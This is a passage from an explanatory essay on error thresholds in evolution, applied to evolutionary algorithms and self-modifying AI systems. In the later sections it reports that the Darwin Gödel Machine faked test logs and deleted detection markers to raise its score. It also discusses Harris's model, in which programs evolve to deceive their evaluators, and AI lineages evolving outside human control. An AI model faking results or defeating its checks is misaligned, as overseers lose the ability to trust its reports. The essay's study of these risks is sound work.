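| 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The winner changes at m = 1.35. In general, it changes where m equals the natural logarithm of the speed ratio divided by the difference between the two lethal shares (a). In Wilke and Adami's own example, the faster type has a speed advantage of only 10% and a lethal share of 40%, compared with 20% for the slower type, and the slower type wins above 0.48 mutations per copy. In this model, a type with a tenfold speed advantage always wins below 2.3 mutations per copy, because the two lethal shares can't differ by more than 1.

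The robust program also spreads quickly. At m = 2, a population that starts with equal numbers of both programs has seven robust ones for every fast one after ten generations. Wilke and Adami describe calculations in which even a single robust mutant has some chance of taking over whenever its descendants would eventually outgrow the established type. That chance depends mainly on how well its close mutants work, and hardly at all on its own copying speed.

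The effect also occurs without lethal mutations, as an appendix to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) shows for smooth, bell-shaped peaks. Suppose a design has k traits, a mutation typically shifts each by an amount g, and the peak has width w in every direction. The population's long-run growth is then about the peak's height times e^(−kg/2w). With ten traits and mutations of size 0.01, a peak of width 0.5 needs to be only about 8% higher than a peak of width 2 to give the same growth. With mutations of size 0.1, it needs to be more than twice as high. Larger mutations therefore favour flatter designs, as more frequent mutations do.

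The fast program's disappearance is an error threshold, although the population survives it. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) show in *Quasispecies Made Simple* that one fitness landscape can contain several such thresholds in a hierarchy. As the mutation rate rises, a population can lose its highest, narrowest peak first and lower, broader ones later. Small populations lose the first peak at lower mutation rates. *Critical Mutation Rate has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* reports that the critical rate is nearly constant in large populations but falls steeply in small ones, where chance alone can remove the members on the narrow peak.

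Evidence from living things came more slowly. In 2003 Wilke and Adami wrote that virologists had no clear experimental proof of a slower-replicating virus displacing a faster one in this way. *Critical Mutation Rate has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* later listed RNA viruses among the systems where researchers had seen it.

### Evolving Turing machines

A program in Avida has to copy itself, which restricts what it can evolve into. In *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines*, Musso and Feverati (2011) removed this restriction by evolving Turing machines that the simulation copied. A Turing machine is a minimal computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of instructions. Each machine had to write a fixed pattern of 1s and 0s, taken from the binary digits of π, on a tape of 300 cells. It gained one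 point for each correct 1 and lost three for each misplaced 1. The pattern contained 125 1s, so a perfect score was 125.

Each population had 300 machines, which each started with a single state (a pair of instructions) and evolved for 50,000 generations. The program added states that had no effect unless a later mutation brought them into use. Each instruction had three entries, and every entry changed with a fixed probability per generation, u, so no machine was guaranteed to survive unchanged. The machines then competed in random pairs. The one with the higher score left two copies and the other left none, while equal scores gave one copy each.

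The rarest and best machine wins nearly every contest it enters, so it leaves about two copies. It persists only if more than half of its copies have no harmful mutation, which is Eigen's condition with σ = 2. Musso and Feverati assume that every mutation in an instruction the machine actually uses is harmful. A machine with C working instructions then has 3C vulnerable entries, and the condition becomes

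(1 − u)^(3C) > 1/2

The limit is about 31 working instructions at the highest mutation rate tested, 0.00735 per entry, and about 635 at a rate of 0.000364. The limit is lower if the better machine replaces its rival only some of the time. For example, if it does so in one contest out of ten, the best type is lost once 9% of its copies are faulty.

In the 3,740 simulations, machines seldom had more working instructions than the formula allows. At high mutation rates, populations reached this limit and soon lost each new improvement, so their scores stopped rising and fluctuated around a fixed level. Musso and Feverati also calculated how long a new best type should last in a population of 300. The simulations closely matched this calculation above the threshold, where types disappeared quickly, but not below it, mainly because types there should last much longer than the 50,000 generations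 of a run.

The best average score, 50.6, came at the intermediate mutation rate of 0.000364. The best machines at that rate had about 334 working instructions and averaged roughly 0.36 mutations per copy in working code, about half the threshold of 0.69. Scores were worse at lower rates because mutation supplied too little variety, and at higher rates because the machines could not maintain enough working code.

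The machines also used their instructions inefficiently. A machine with 300 working instructions can write any pattern perfectly, but the best score in any run was 70, and machines that scored 47 used anywhere from 131 to 443 instructions. Once a population had filled its allowance with inefficient code, it took a very long time to evolve more compact code.

Musso and Feverati conclude that evolution pushes populations of Turing machines towards the error threshold, and suggest that this also holds well beyond Turing machines. Their argument works only if performance improves mainly by adding code that mutation can damage. They acknowledge that it also leaves out error correction, which can make a large difference, as it does in bacteria, whose mutation rates are far below Eigen's threshold.

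### Neural networks that copy themselves

In both of these experiments, the researchers set the mutation rate. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (Shvartzman and Ram, 2024), it instead depended on the organisms themselves, a population of 1,000 neural networks. A string of 100 bits specified each network's design. Every new network trained from scratch to recognise handwritten digits and to copy strings of bits. Its accuracy at recognising digits determined how many offspring it left, and its copying errors were the mutations those offspring inherited.

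After 805 generations, a mutation moved one layer of a network from copying to recognition. Fertility rose from 0.93 to 0.96, but the mutation rate rose from below 0.02 to 5.5 per copy. By Eigen's formula, a 3% advantage can offset only about 0.03 harmful mutations per copy. The network had improved at its main task, but unless nearly all the new mutations were harmless, the harm far outweighed the benefit. Copying accuracy also depended on conditions unrelated to copying, since the networks made 2.3 times as many copying errors when Shvartzman and Ram replaced the digits with random images.

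In *Novelty and imitation within the brain* (2021), Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues had networks copy one another's solutions to puzzles with 20 interacting yes-or-no choices. The network with the best output in each neighbourhood trained its neighbours to reproduce that output, while random noise disrupted the training. Raising the noise to a certain level made the population's accumulated progress break down abruptly, whereas weakening selection instead made it decline gradually.

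Eigen's theory predicts this abrupt breakdown, but part of the abruptness may come from how the researchers read the network's signals. Each choice depended only on whether the signal was above or below a cut-off at a given moment. Noise too weak to push the signal across the cut-off changes no choices, but slightly stronger noise can change many at once.

### Random edits to ordinary software

Programs written by people often still pass their tests after a random edit, even though they did not evolve to tolerate mutation. In *Software mutational robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2014) randomly deleted, copied or swapped statements or machine instructions in 22 programs, including 14 pieces of production software. They ran each program's tests after every edit, and more than 30% of the edits left the program passing all of them.

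That is close to the 31% of changes that were harmless in the yeast transfer RNA Takeuchi and colleagues studied. Later work found that the share depends on the kind of edit. In 2019, Harrand and colleagues reported making tens of thousands of working variants of six Java programs. When they aimed their edits at parts of the code that usually tolerate change, between 58% and 73% of variants passed the tests.

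By Takeuchi and colleagues' formula, the error threshold rises by about 43% if 30% of edits are harmless. A lineage whose best version leaves two copies can then tolerate about one random edit per copy, compared with 0.69 if every edit were harmful. With ten copies, it can tolerate 3.3 instead of 2.3.

A program can also pass its tests and still be damaged. Software engineers check their tests by deliberately inserting faults, and treat an undetected fault as a sign of a gap. If one in ten passing edits breaks something that no test covers, then after ten passing edits 65% of programs have at least one hidden fault. The measured robustness of software therefore reflects both real robustness and weak testing, and the 2014 figure doesn't separate the two.

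### Eigen's condition in search algorithms

An evolutionary algorithm looks for good designs by mutating and selecting them inside a computer. In the simplest kind, a design is a string of n bits, and each bit flips with probability χ/n when the algorithm copies it, so a copy has χ flips on average. The chance that a copy is unchanged is

(1 − χ/n)^n ≈ e^(−χ)

Many such algorithms discard all parents after each generation. If the best design leaves r copies on average, about r·e^(−χ) of them have no errors. The best design is likely to last only if this number is above 1, so χ must be below ln r. This is Eigen's condition, with r in place of σ.

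The value of r depends on how the algorithm selects. If it fills each place in the next generation with the better of two randomly chosen designs, the best design leaves about two copies and χ must be below 0.69, the same limit as for the Turing machines. If it takes the best of ten, χ can be as high as 2.3.

In 2010 the computer scientist Per Kristian Lehre proved that above this limit, such an algorithm needs exponential time to solve a problem with a single optimum. Each additional bit multiplies the time by some factor. Researchers later proved that below the limit, the same algorithms solve many simple problems in a reasonable time if the population is large enough.

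If an algorithm keeps only one design at a time, the number of offspring it needs depends on n. Jonathan Rowe and Dirk Sudholt proved in 2014 that if the best offspring replaces the current design each generation and χ is 1, the algorithm needs at least about 5·log₁₀ n offspring per generation to avoid exponential time. For 1,000 bits, that is about 15.

The reason is clearest when one bit is still wrong. Each offspring has a 63% chance of being faulty, so all 15 are faulty in only 0.1% of generations, while at least one corrects the last bit in 0.55%. With five offspring, all are faulty in 10% of generations and at least one corrects the bit in only 0.18%. The five-offspring search stops improving when about 45 of its 1,000 bits are still wrong.

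### The 1/n rule

A low mutation rate preserves good designs but seldom improves them. Suppose exactly one of n bits is wrong, and each bit flips with probability p. A copy is perfect only if the wrong bit flips and the other n − 1 don't, which has probability

p(1 − p)^(n−1)

The slope of this expression is (1 − p)^(n−2)·(1 − np), which is zero at p = 1/n. The best rate is therefore one flip per copy on average. At that rate, the chance of success is about 1/(en), where e is about 2.718, or one copy in 270 for 100 bits.

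The chance of success is proportional to χ·e^(−χ). Orr's speed of adaptation, U·e^(−U/s), has the same form with s = 1, because here a single new fault ruins the improvement. As with Orr's formula, a rate that is too high does more harm than one that is too low by the same factor. With 100 bits, a rate five times too high makes success 12 times less likely, compared with 2.3 times for a rate five times too low.

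The rule holds for the whole search, not only for the last bit. In 2013 Carsten Witt analysed problems in which each bit adds a fixed amount to the score, regardless of the other bits. A search that keeps the better of parent and offspring, and flips an average of χ of the n bits in each offspring, needs about (e^χ/χ)·n·ln n trials. This number is smallest at χ = 1.

The rule of flipping each bit with probability 1/n, where n is the number of bits, fails when bits depend on one another. Suppose a design is at a local peak, where three bits have to change together and changing only two of them makes the design worse. The best rate is then 3/n, which with 100 bits produces the needed change almost four times as often as 1/n.

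Another exception is a task whose steps have to work in order, where the score counts the correct bits before the first wrong one. Early in such a search, flipping later bits does no harm, because they don't count yet. Böttcher, Doerr and Neumann showed in 2010 that the best fixed rate is about 1.59/n. With 100 bits, the search takes about 7,700 trials at that rate, compared with 8,600 at 1/n. Lowering the rate as the run of correct bits grows reduces this to about 6,800. Musso and Feverati suggest the same schedule for their Turing machines, mutating often while the working code is short and less often as it grows.

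### What elitism protects

Under elitism, a search algorithm always keeps the best solution found so far unchanged, much as a laboratory can keep a locked copy of an AI system. Eigen's condition then no longer determines whether the best solution survives, because that solution doesn't have to survive copying. A high mutation rate still makes improvements rare, as the table shows for 1,000 bits.

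| Mean flips per copy (χ) | Perfect copies | Copies the best design must leave if parents are discarded | Trials to correct the last wrong bit with elitism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.1 | 11,000 |
| 1 | 37% | 2.7 | 2,700 |
| 2 | 14% | 7.4 | 3,700 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 150 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 0.004% | 23,000 | 2.3 million |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 590 million | 29 billion |

With elitism, a search slows down gradually as χ rises instead of suddenly losing its best design. At χ = 5, a search that discards parents needs to make 150 copies of its best design in every generation to avoid losing it, while an elitist search keeps its best design and only progresses 11 times more slowly than at χ = 1. At χ = 20, the elitist search still keeps its best design but has, for practical purposes, stopped improving.

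Improvements become rarer as the design gets better, especially at high mutation rates. If 100 of the 1,000 bits are wrong, about one copy in 25 is an improvement at χ = 1 and one in 800 at χ = 10. If only ten are wrong, about one copy in 270 is an improvement at χ = 1 and one in 130,000 at χ = 10. A search with too high a mutation rate can therefore make steady progress at first, then stall and appear to have found the best possible design.

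Keeping the mutation rate per bit constant as designs grow has the same result. At 1% per bit, correcting the last wrong bit takes about 270 trials in a 100-bit design, 2.3 million in a 1,000-bit design, and more than 50 billion in a 2,000-bit design.

Elitism can also trap a search on the wrong peak. Dang, Eremeev and Lehre proved in 2021 that on certain problems with narrow local peaks, an elitist algorithm needs exponential time, while one that discards parents can be fast. At a suitable mutation rate, most of the population in the non-elitist algorithm can't stay on the narrow peak and explores the surrounding valley. This approach uses survival of the flattest, and it depends on setting the mutation rate close to the error threshold but below it for the designs worth keeping.

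### When a rising score hides lost ground

The quality of the score limits how much protection elitism gives. Computer scientists call a problem monotone if correcting any wrong bit, with the rest unchanged, always raises the score. Such a problem has no local peaks, so one might expect any elitist search to solve it quickly.

Doerr, Jansen and colleagues showed in 2013 that changing the mutation rate by a constant factor can make a search take exponential time. They studied a search that keeps the offspring whenever it scores at least as well as the parent. If χ is below 1, the search solves every monotone problem in time at most proportional to n·ln n. If χ is 16 or more, it takes exponential time on some monotone problems.

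Johannes Lengler and Angelika Steger narrowed the gap in 2018 by lowering the upper figure to about 2.2. A year later, they and Anders Martinsson proved that the search remains fast, taking time of order n·(ln n)², up to some value slightly above 1. These results leave open what happens between that value and 2.2.

The figure of 1 comes from comparing how many bits an accepted copy corrects with how many it breaks. To score higher than its parent, the copy must correct at least one wrong bit. It also breaks at most about χ correct bits on average, because copies with more damage are less likely to be accepted. If χ is below 1, the average accepted copy therefore has more correct bits than its parent.

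At higher rates, a search that never accepts a lower score can still move away from the optimum if the problem is built so that the score rises while the number of correct bits falls. The score weights one group of bits heavily at a time, and the heavy weight shifts to another group as the search advances. Suppose the weighted group has a third of the bits and χ is 3. A copy that corrects one bit in the group and leaves the rest of the group unchanged is accepted, but on average it also breaks two bits outside the group.

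These problems are artificial, and the proofs don't show how common such problems are in practice. For problems with fixed weights, Witt's result shows that multiplying the mutation rate by a constant changes the search time only by a constant factor. The difficulty arises when the features that add most to the score differ from one stage of the search to another.

### When tests are noisy

Elitism also depends on measuring correctly which design is better. Suppose each test misreads one random bit of the design with probability q before scoring it, and the search retests both parent and offspring for every comparison. Near the optimum, almost every bit is correct, so a misreading almost always lowers a design's score by one point. If this happens to the parent, an offspring with one newly incorrect bit ties with it and replaces it.

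With χ = 1, about 1/e of offspring have exactly one broken bit, so the search loses a bit with probability q/e per generation. If j bits are wrong, it corrects one with probability j/(en). Gains and losses balance when j = qn. The number of wrong bits then follows a Poisson distribution with mean qn, so the search spends a fraction e^(−qn) of its time at the optimum. The table applies this approximation to 1,000 bits.

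| Chance of a misreading (q) | Average number of wrong bits | Share of time at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.005% |
| 2% | 20 | 0.0000002% |

Stefan Droste proved the corresponding threshold in 2004. For a design of n bits, the search reaches the optimum in polynomial time if the tests' error rate q is at most of order (ln n)/n, and takes longer than any polynomial in n if q grows faster than that. For 1,000 bits, (ln n)/n is 0.7%. Larger designs therefore need more reliable tests, just as longer sequences need more accurate copying in Eigen's model.

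Repeating the test greatly reduces the number of wrong bits. At q = 5%, a search that tests each design once has about 50 wrong bits on average and almost never reaches the optimum. If it tests each design five times and uses the median score, the result is wrong only when at least three of the five tests are wrong, which happens 0.12% of the time. The average falls to about 1.2 wrong bits, and the search spends roughly 31% of its time at the optimum.

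Storing a design's first score instead of retesting it prevents these losses but can cause the opposite problem. If a test sometimes scores designs too high, the search may record a score of 90 for a design whose true score is 80. It then rejects every design that scores between 80 and 90, although each is probably better than the one it keeps.

Keeping a population of designs also protects a search against noise. Christian Gießen and Timo Kötzing proved in 2016 that a search with a population size proportional to ln n can succeed at noise levels far above those at which a search with a single design fails. In a population, one misjudged comparison removes only one of several good designs, and the others can replace it.

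## Whether AI self-modification has an error threshold

A search algorithm that discards its parents has an error threshold, but one that keeps its best design and measures it reliably does not. An AI system that modifies itself could resemble either, depending on what its developers store and how well they test. The argument that it has a threshold goes like this:

1. Some self-modifications damage the system.
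2. Later versions inherit the damage, including damage to the ability to make good modifications.
3. The system and its developers can find and remove only so much damage in a given time.
4. Above some rate of self-modification, damage therefore builds up faster than anyone removes it, and the system gets worse.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Suppose again that each version contains *n* changes and that a share *p* of them carry a harmful fault that no test catches. Each version then adds *np* faults, and whether these accumulate depends on how people remove old ones. If *p* is 1% and reviewers can fix at most five faults per version, they can keep up with 500 changes per version. This lineage therefore has a threshold at 500 changes per version, above which faults accumulate without limit.

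Now suppose that each old fault has a fixed chance *d* of being found and fixed in each version. More faults then lead to more repairs, and the number of faults settles at *np/d* for any *n*. If *d* is 20%, 100 changes per version leave the system with five faults and 1,000 changes leave it with 50. The system gets steadily worse as *n* rises, but there is no threshold, as there was none on the multiplicative landscape.

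Feedback brings the threshold back. If every fault already in the system raises *p* by a small amount *c*, a version with D faults is followed by one with

D′ = np + (1 − d + nc)·D

This has the same form as Orgel's equation for faulty protein-making. If *nc* is below *d*, the number of faults settles at *np*/(*d* − *nc*). For example, if *p* is 1%, *d* is 20% and *c* is 0.1 percentage points, it settles at 10 with 100 changes per version and at 90 with 180. With 200 or more changes per version, faults accumulate until nearly every change is faulty.

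These numbers are invented, but they show that, besides the three premises, the argument needs either damage that makes later modifications worse or a fixed limit on repairs. A system whose faults are all in, say, its knowledge of geography would decline gradually.

### Changes made for a reason

The usual objection to the first premise is that mutations are random, while an AI system or its developers usually have a reason for an edit. In Fisher's model, changes aimed even roughly toward the optimum can safely be much larger than random ones.

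*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical agent that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after formally proving that the rewrite is beneficial. If its proofs covered everything that mattered, *p* would be zero and no rate of change would be too high.

A proof can cover only what the formal definition of "beneficial" includes, though. Programmers can define precisely what a sorting program should do, but nobody has such a definition of good medical advice. A Gödel machine would also have to reject any good change that it couldn't prove was beneficial.

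Working systems use tests instead of proofs. Sakana AI's coding agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, edits its own code and tries each new version on programming tasks. The paper *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults to fix, rose from 20% to 50%. Sakana AI argues that better coding also makes the agent better at modifying itself, which would mean that the feedback in the equation above works in the system's favour.

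It is hard to say how often such edits do hidden damage. In August 2025 METR published a small study in which an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests in 38% of attempts, but none of the code that METR reviewed was ready to use without further work. Often the documentation, the tests or the general quality of the code fell short. The study shows that code can pass its tests and still have many shortcomings, but it gives no estimate of *p* today, because most of those shortcomings are not harmful mutations and the model is now old.

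A direct estimate of *p* would require following accepted edits for months to see which ones turned out to be harmful. Published success rates usually measure only whether edits pass tests, while *p* counts the faults that tests miss.

Faults in designed changes can also be correlated. Eigen assumed that each letter is miscopied independently, but a programmer or an AI system with one mistaken belief can make the same mistake in ten places. If versions have one hidden fault on average and faults are independent, 37% of versions have none. With the same average but faults in groups of ten, 90% of versions have none and the rest have about ten each.

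If faults come in groups of ten, many more copies are perfect than if the same number of faults occurred independently. By Eigen's formula, a lineage could then tolerate ten times as many faults per copy. Ten related faults should also be easier to notice than one, unless they come from a mistaken belief that also shaped the tests.

### Versions that developers can restore

The second premise is true of organisms because each generation has to copy its genome from the last. A developer who has stored an exact copy of the best version can return to it even if later generations copy it incorrectly. Rollback therefore removes the original reason for an error threshold, much as elitism does in a search algorithm.

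Restoring an earlier version of an AI system helps only if developers notice that the current one is worse. The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more they lose by going back, because rollback also discards the good changes made since. In ordinary code, developers can sometimes undo one edit and keep the others, but retraining changes many weights together, so undoing part of it is much harder.

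A version from six months ago also lacks later security fixes, and other programs may no longer work with it. A company may keep a version it knows to be faulty if restoring the old one would put it too far behind competitors.

Damage that prevents a system from reproducing does not spread. Zhang and colleagues explain that in von Neumann's self-copying machine, a fault in the core machinery leaves the offspring sterile or dead, while a change to an added module passes to all descendants. Likewise, an AI system that can no longer produce a working successor ends its own branch, and developers can go back to its parent. A system that has become slightly worse at judging its own changes is more dangerous to the lineage, because it continues to produce successors that run.

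The Darwin Gödel Machine stores a growing archive of agents rather than a single backup, and new modifications can branch off from any of them. If one line of edits yields no improvement, the search can continue from an agent that predates those edits.

An archive is simplest when a system changes in distinct versions, but some agents change continuously. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, give the example of Continual Harness, an agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory while it runs, without a reset. They want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and model merges, and to sign each variant so that it can be revoked. These records would make rollback practical for agents that have spread to many users. Without them, developers might know that an earlier memory was better but not which running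 agents had inherited the damaged version.

### Whether checks can keep up

The third premise depends on a limit to how much damage people can find in a given time. Human reviewers have such a limit, but automatic checks can grow with computing power. A company that makes ten times as many changes can, in principle, run ten times as many tests.

Testing works well for common faults, but rare ones need far more of it. To be 95% sure that a version fails less than once in a million uses, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure. That may be feasible for a small program, but the trials must also resemble real use, and every new version needs its own. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, make a similar point about complex AI systems. They expect evaluation to be "phenotypic", meaning that testers judge a system by its behaviour rather than its inner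 workings, which limits what testers can learn about rare catastrophic failures.

Adding checks helps only to the extent that they fail independently. If each check misses 10% of faults independently, three checks together miss only 0.1%. But if 5% of faults are invisible to every check, and each check independently misses 10% of the rest, one check misses 14.5% of faults, three miss 5.1%, and 30 still miss 5%.

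Some evidence suggests that such shared blind spots are common. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models picking at random among three wrong options would do so 33% of the time.

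These two results make it unsafe to multiply the miss rates of several similar checkers as though the checkers were independent, although neither measures how often an AI system misses faults in its own modifications. Running a program and comparing its output with a known answer is less exposed to this problem than having a second language model read the code, provided that the system can't alter the check.

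Sakana AI reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes claimed to have run tests that it had never run, and printed a fake log showing that they had passed. When the researchers rewarded it for reducing this behaviour, some versions deleted the markers that the scoring program used to detect it, which raised their scores without fixing the problem. The researchers discovered this because they could trace every change through the archive.

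So even with plentiful computing power, checks are limited in the share of faults they can find, rather than in the number they find per day. By the calculation above, a fixed share would give no threshold unless hidden faults also damage later modifications. Faults that damage the checks do this, so the checks are the most important thing to prevent the system from altering.

### A lineage without competitors

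Eigen's condition also depends on competition, which the four-step argument leaves out. A sequence in his tank survives copying errors because it outcompetes its mutants by a factor σ, and it can tolerate up to about ln σ errors per copy. If each version of an AI system simply replaces the last, it has no competitors, so σ is in effect 1. Since ln 1 is zero, any error rate is then above the threshold. If each version has a 1% chance of adding a fault and nobody removes old ones, the chance that the lineage is still free of faults is 37% after 100 versions and 0.7% after 500.

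A lineage can lose its fault-free state and still improve. If each version gains 2% from improvements and loses 1% to new faults, the lineage gets better indefinitely while carrying more and more faults. Whether a lone lineage improves depends on the average effect of a change, which Eigen's formula doesn't include.

Most developers apply another kind of selection by comparing a new version with the old one before releasing it. The two designs compete, and the better one survives if the test identifies it correctly. This makes the lineage much more like an elitist search, which depends just as much on reliable tests.

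### Model collapse

In the best-known AI experiment on inheritance without selection, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on text generated by the one before it (*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, 2024). By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval churches produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

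The researchers called this model collapse. Rare material disappears first. If a fact occurs in one sentence out of 1,000 and a model generates 1,000 sentences for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none contains the fact, in which case the successor has no way of learning it.

A bell curve also loses variety when it is repeatedly refitted to its own samples. If each generation draws 100 samples from the current curve and fits a new one to them by maximum likelihood, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation, to 37% of the original after 100 generations. Genetic drift removes variety from an asexual population of 100 at the same rate. Model collapse is closer to drift than to Eigen's threshold, because nothing in the experiment selected good text over bad.

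Models degrade much less when the original data is preserved. In one version of the experiment, Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in every generation, and the models got only slightly worse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing old data with generated data in each generation to adding the generated data to the old. In the paper's mathematical model, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations when data was replaced, but never rose above about 1.6 times its initial value when data accumulated. Experiments with language and image models showed the same contrast.

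*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is less reassuring. It shows that even a small fixed share of generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The two results are compatible because the first is about whether errors grow from generation to generation, while the second is about whether more data still helps.

Model collapse is evidence for the second premise, since faults did pass from one model to the next and accumulate. But the training procedure that caused it was unusual, because each generation discarded the original data and learned only from the previous model's unfiltered output. A developer who keeps the original data, filters generated text and compares each model with the last removes most of the conditions that caused the collapse.

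### Harris's tree of programs

All these objections concern what a lineage keeps. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, a preprint by Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, models programs that design their own successors. It replaces the fitness landscape with an endless branching tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and each branch leads to a successor that the program has some probability of designing.

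In the model, a lineage never returns to an earlier point on the tree. One terabyte of memory can hold about 10^2,400,000,000,000 different programs, so a directed process is very unlikely to repeat an old design. If a program copies itself, the copy is a new point with the same fitness.

Humans don't control which successors a program designs, but they decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. That amount is the program's fitness, *f*. A program with a fitness of 3 triples its share of the computing power before any competition, and one that can't produce a successor has a fitness of zero. Harris leaves open whether humans decide by judgement or by an objective test.

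The total size of a lineage grows each generation by the average fitness of its current members. Harris calls its long-run growth rate the lineage exponent, *g*. If the averages in successive generations are f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, then over many generations *s*

g = (f₀ × f₁ × … × f_(s−1))^(1/s)

This is a geometric mean, so one generation with an average fitness of zero ends the lineage, however fit the others were. (If a lineage alternates between good and bad periods that keep getting longer, *g* never settles, and Harris uses an upper and a lower value instead.)

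The lineage exponent can favour a program that looks worse at first. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have 1.5, while program B has a fitness of 1 and its descendants have 2. A's lineage is larger for the first four generations, but B's lineage is slightly larger than A's after five and 79 times as large after 20. Selection over many generations therefore rewards the ability to design good designers, which a test of present performance may miss.

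A program's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes everything the program's lineage can achieve. In every generation, some branches lose part of the potential they inherited. Any branch whose exponent falls below the original program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population, even if it flourishes for a while.

### Preserved and locked copies

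The model so far does not guarantee improvement. Harris gives the example of a single-branch tree, in which every program designs exactly one successor. Fitness can then take any sequence of values, including one that falls towards zero. As in the earlier case of the lone lineage, each program makes up 100% of the population at its step, however low its fitness, because selection has no competing programs to act on.

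Harris finds such a decline counterintuitive, since a self-designing AI would be unlikely to build a worse successor on purpose. But he notes that an AI might have to lose fitness temporarily to succeed later, as can happen on a fitness landscape with many peaks.

His first safeguard requires that at least a share η of every program's successors be as fit as the program itself. Follow only those successors. A program of fitness *f* then has at least ηf of them after one generation, (ηf)² after two, and so on. Its exponent is therefore at least ηf. If f* is the highest fitness that any program in the tree can reach (or approach), the geometric mean fitness of the whole population has a long-run floor of

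η × f*

If η is 30% and f* is 10, the floor is 3. The formula resembles Qσ, the average reproduction rate at equilibrium in Eigen's model. Harris's condition is easier to meet than Eigen's, because a successor can change completely as long as it is no less fit.

The floor applies to the long-run average, so fitness can still swing above and below it. In one of Harris's examples, the best programs have a fitness of 1 and side branches appear with different fitness in alternate generations. If η is 50% and the fitter side branches have a fitness of 0.5, the population's average alternates between 0.4 and 0.625 forever. The geometric mean of those two values is 0.5, which equals η × f*.

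The second, stronger safeguard requires at least a share η of every program's successors to be locked copies, which have the same fitness as the program and produce only locked copies. If fitness has an upper bound, the population's average fitness then converges to f*, and nearly all programs end up with a fitness close to f*.

The result holds even for a very small η. If f* is 10 and η is 1%, the first safeguard guarantees only 0.1, while the second guarantees convergence to 10. The lineage may lose 99% of its successors in every generation under the first safeguard. A locked line loses that share only once, when the locked copy first appears, and then grows at its full rate. If a locked line with a fitness of 10 starts 100 times smaller than a rival line with a fitness of 9, it overtakes the rival after 44 generations.

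In this model, the danger depends on the share of successors that is preserved, not directly on how often or how drastically programs change. A program can put 99% of its computing power into reckless redesigns as long as the rest goes to an exact copy that nobody alters. This is a strong mathematical argument for keeping old versions running as well as storing them.

The maximum is only the best fitness that this particular tree can reach, which may be far below the best possible. Locked copies also end up with nearly all the computing power, leaving a shrinking share for programs that are still looking for improvements. The model also assumes that each program's fitness is fixed, but a locked copy may become less fit if users' needs or competitors change.

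The model also tracks each lineage's share of an unlimited population. A good lineage with a share of one in a billion therefore never disappears by chance, whereas a laboratory running three versions could easily discard the best one after a misleading test. Harris acknowledges that his programs also don't communicate, respond to one another or to people's behaviour, or merge their code.

### Unlimited fitness and rewarded deception

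Locked copies protect the population less well if fitness has no upper bound. A new program can then be so fit that its successors outnumber all the locked copies made before it. Suppose 10% of its successors are locked copies, 10% are an even fitter program, and 80% don't work. If each new program is fit enough for its successors to far outnumber everything before them, about 80% of the population doesn't work at any given time, although average fitness rises without limit.

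Computing power is finite, so fitness can't grow forever. But the theorem for bounded fitness describes only long-run behavior. A lineage whose fitness keeps jumping upward for 50 generations before reaching a limit could have a large share of failed programs throughout that time.

Harris shows that if a program's average usefulness to people depends smoothly on its fitness and can't be infinitely bad, then usefulness converges along with fitness. But if a single failed program could cause a catastrophe, even a small and shrinking share of failures may be unacceptable.

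The other difficulty is that fitness may reward the wrong thing. In Harris's example, a program's fitness is the sum of two independently varying parts, its real capability and its success at deceiving the people who evaluate it. With locked copies and bounded fitness, evolution maximises both. If capability can contribute up to 80 points and deception up to 20, the population converges to 100 points, which requires the maximum of each.

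Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective, automatic tests, which would remove the advantage of deceiving human judges. He concedes that programs could still evolve to exploit the tests, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did with its scoring markers. His result also holds only if deception brings a net gain. If evaluators catch deception often enough and reject deceptive programs, selection works against deception, though it still favours any deception the evaluators miss.

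### Wild or domesticated

Harris assumes that people control the allocation of computing power. *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, calls this a "breeder" scenario. In the contrasting "ecosystem" scenario, AI systems reproduce in an open environment and selection arises without human control. The paper warns that AI systems capable of full Darwinian evolution may soon emerge.

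The distinction matters for the error threshold because it determines which faults selection removes. A breeder rejects versions that tests show are less useful to people. In an ecosystem, selection removes only the faults that reduce a program's ability to spread. A lineage there could lose its medical knowledge, politeness and obedience without crossing any threshold that mattered to its survival.

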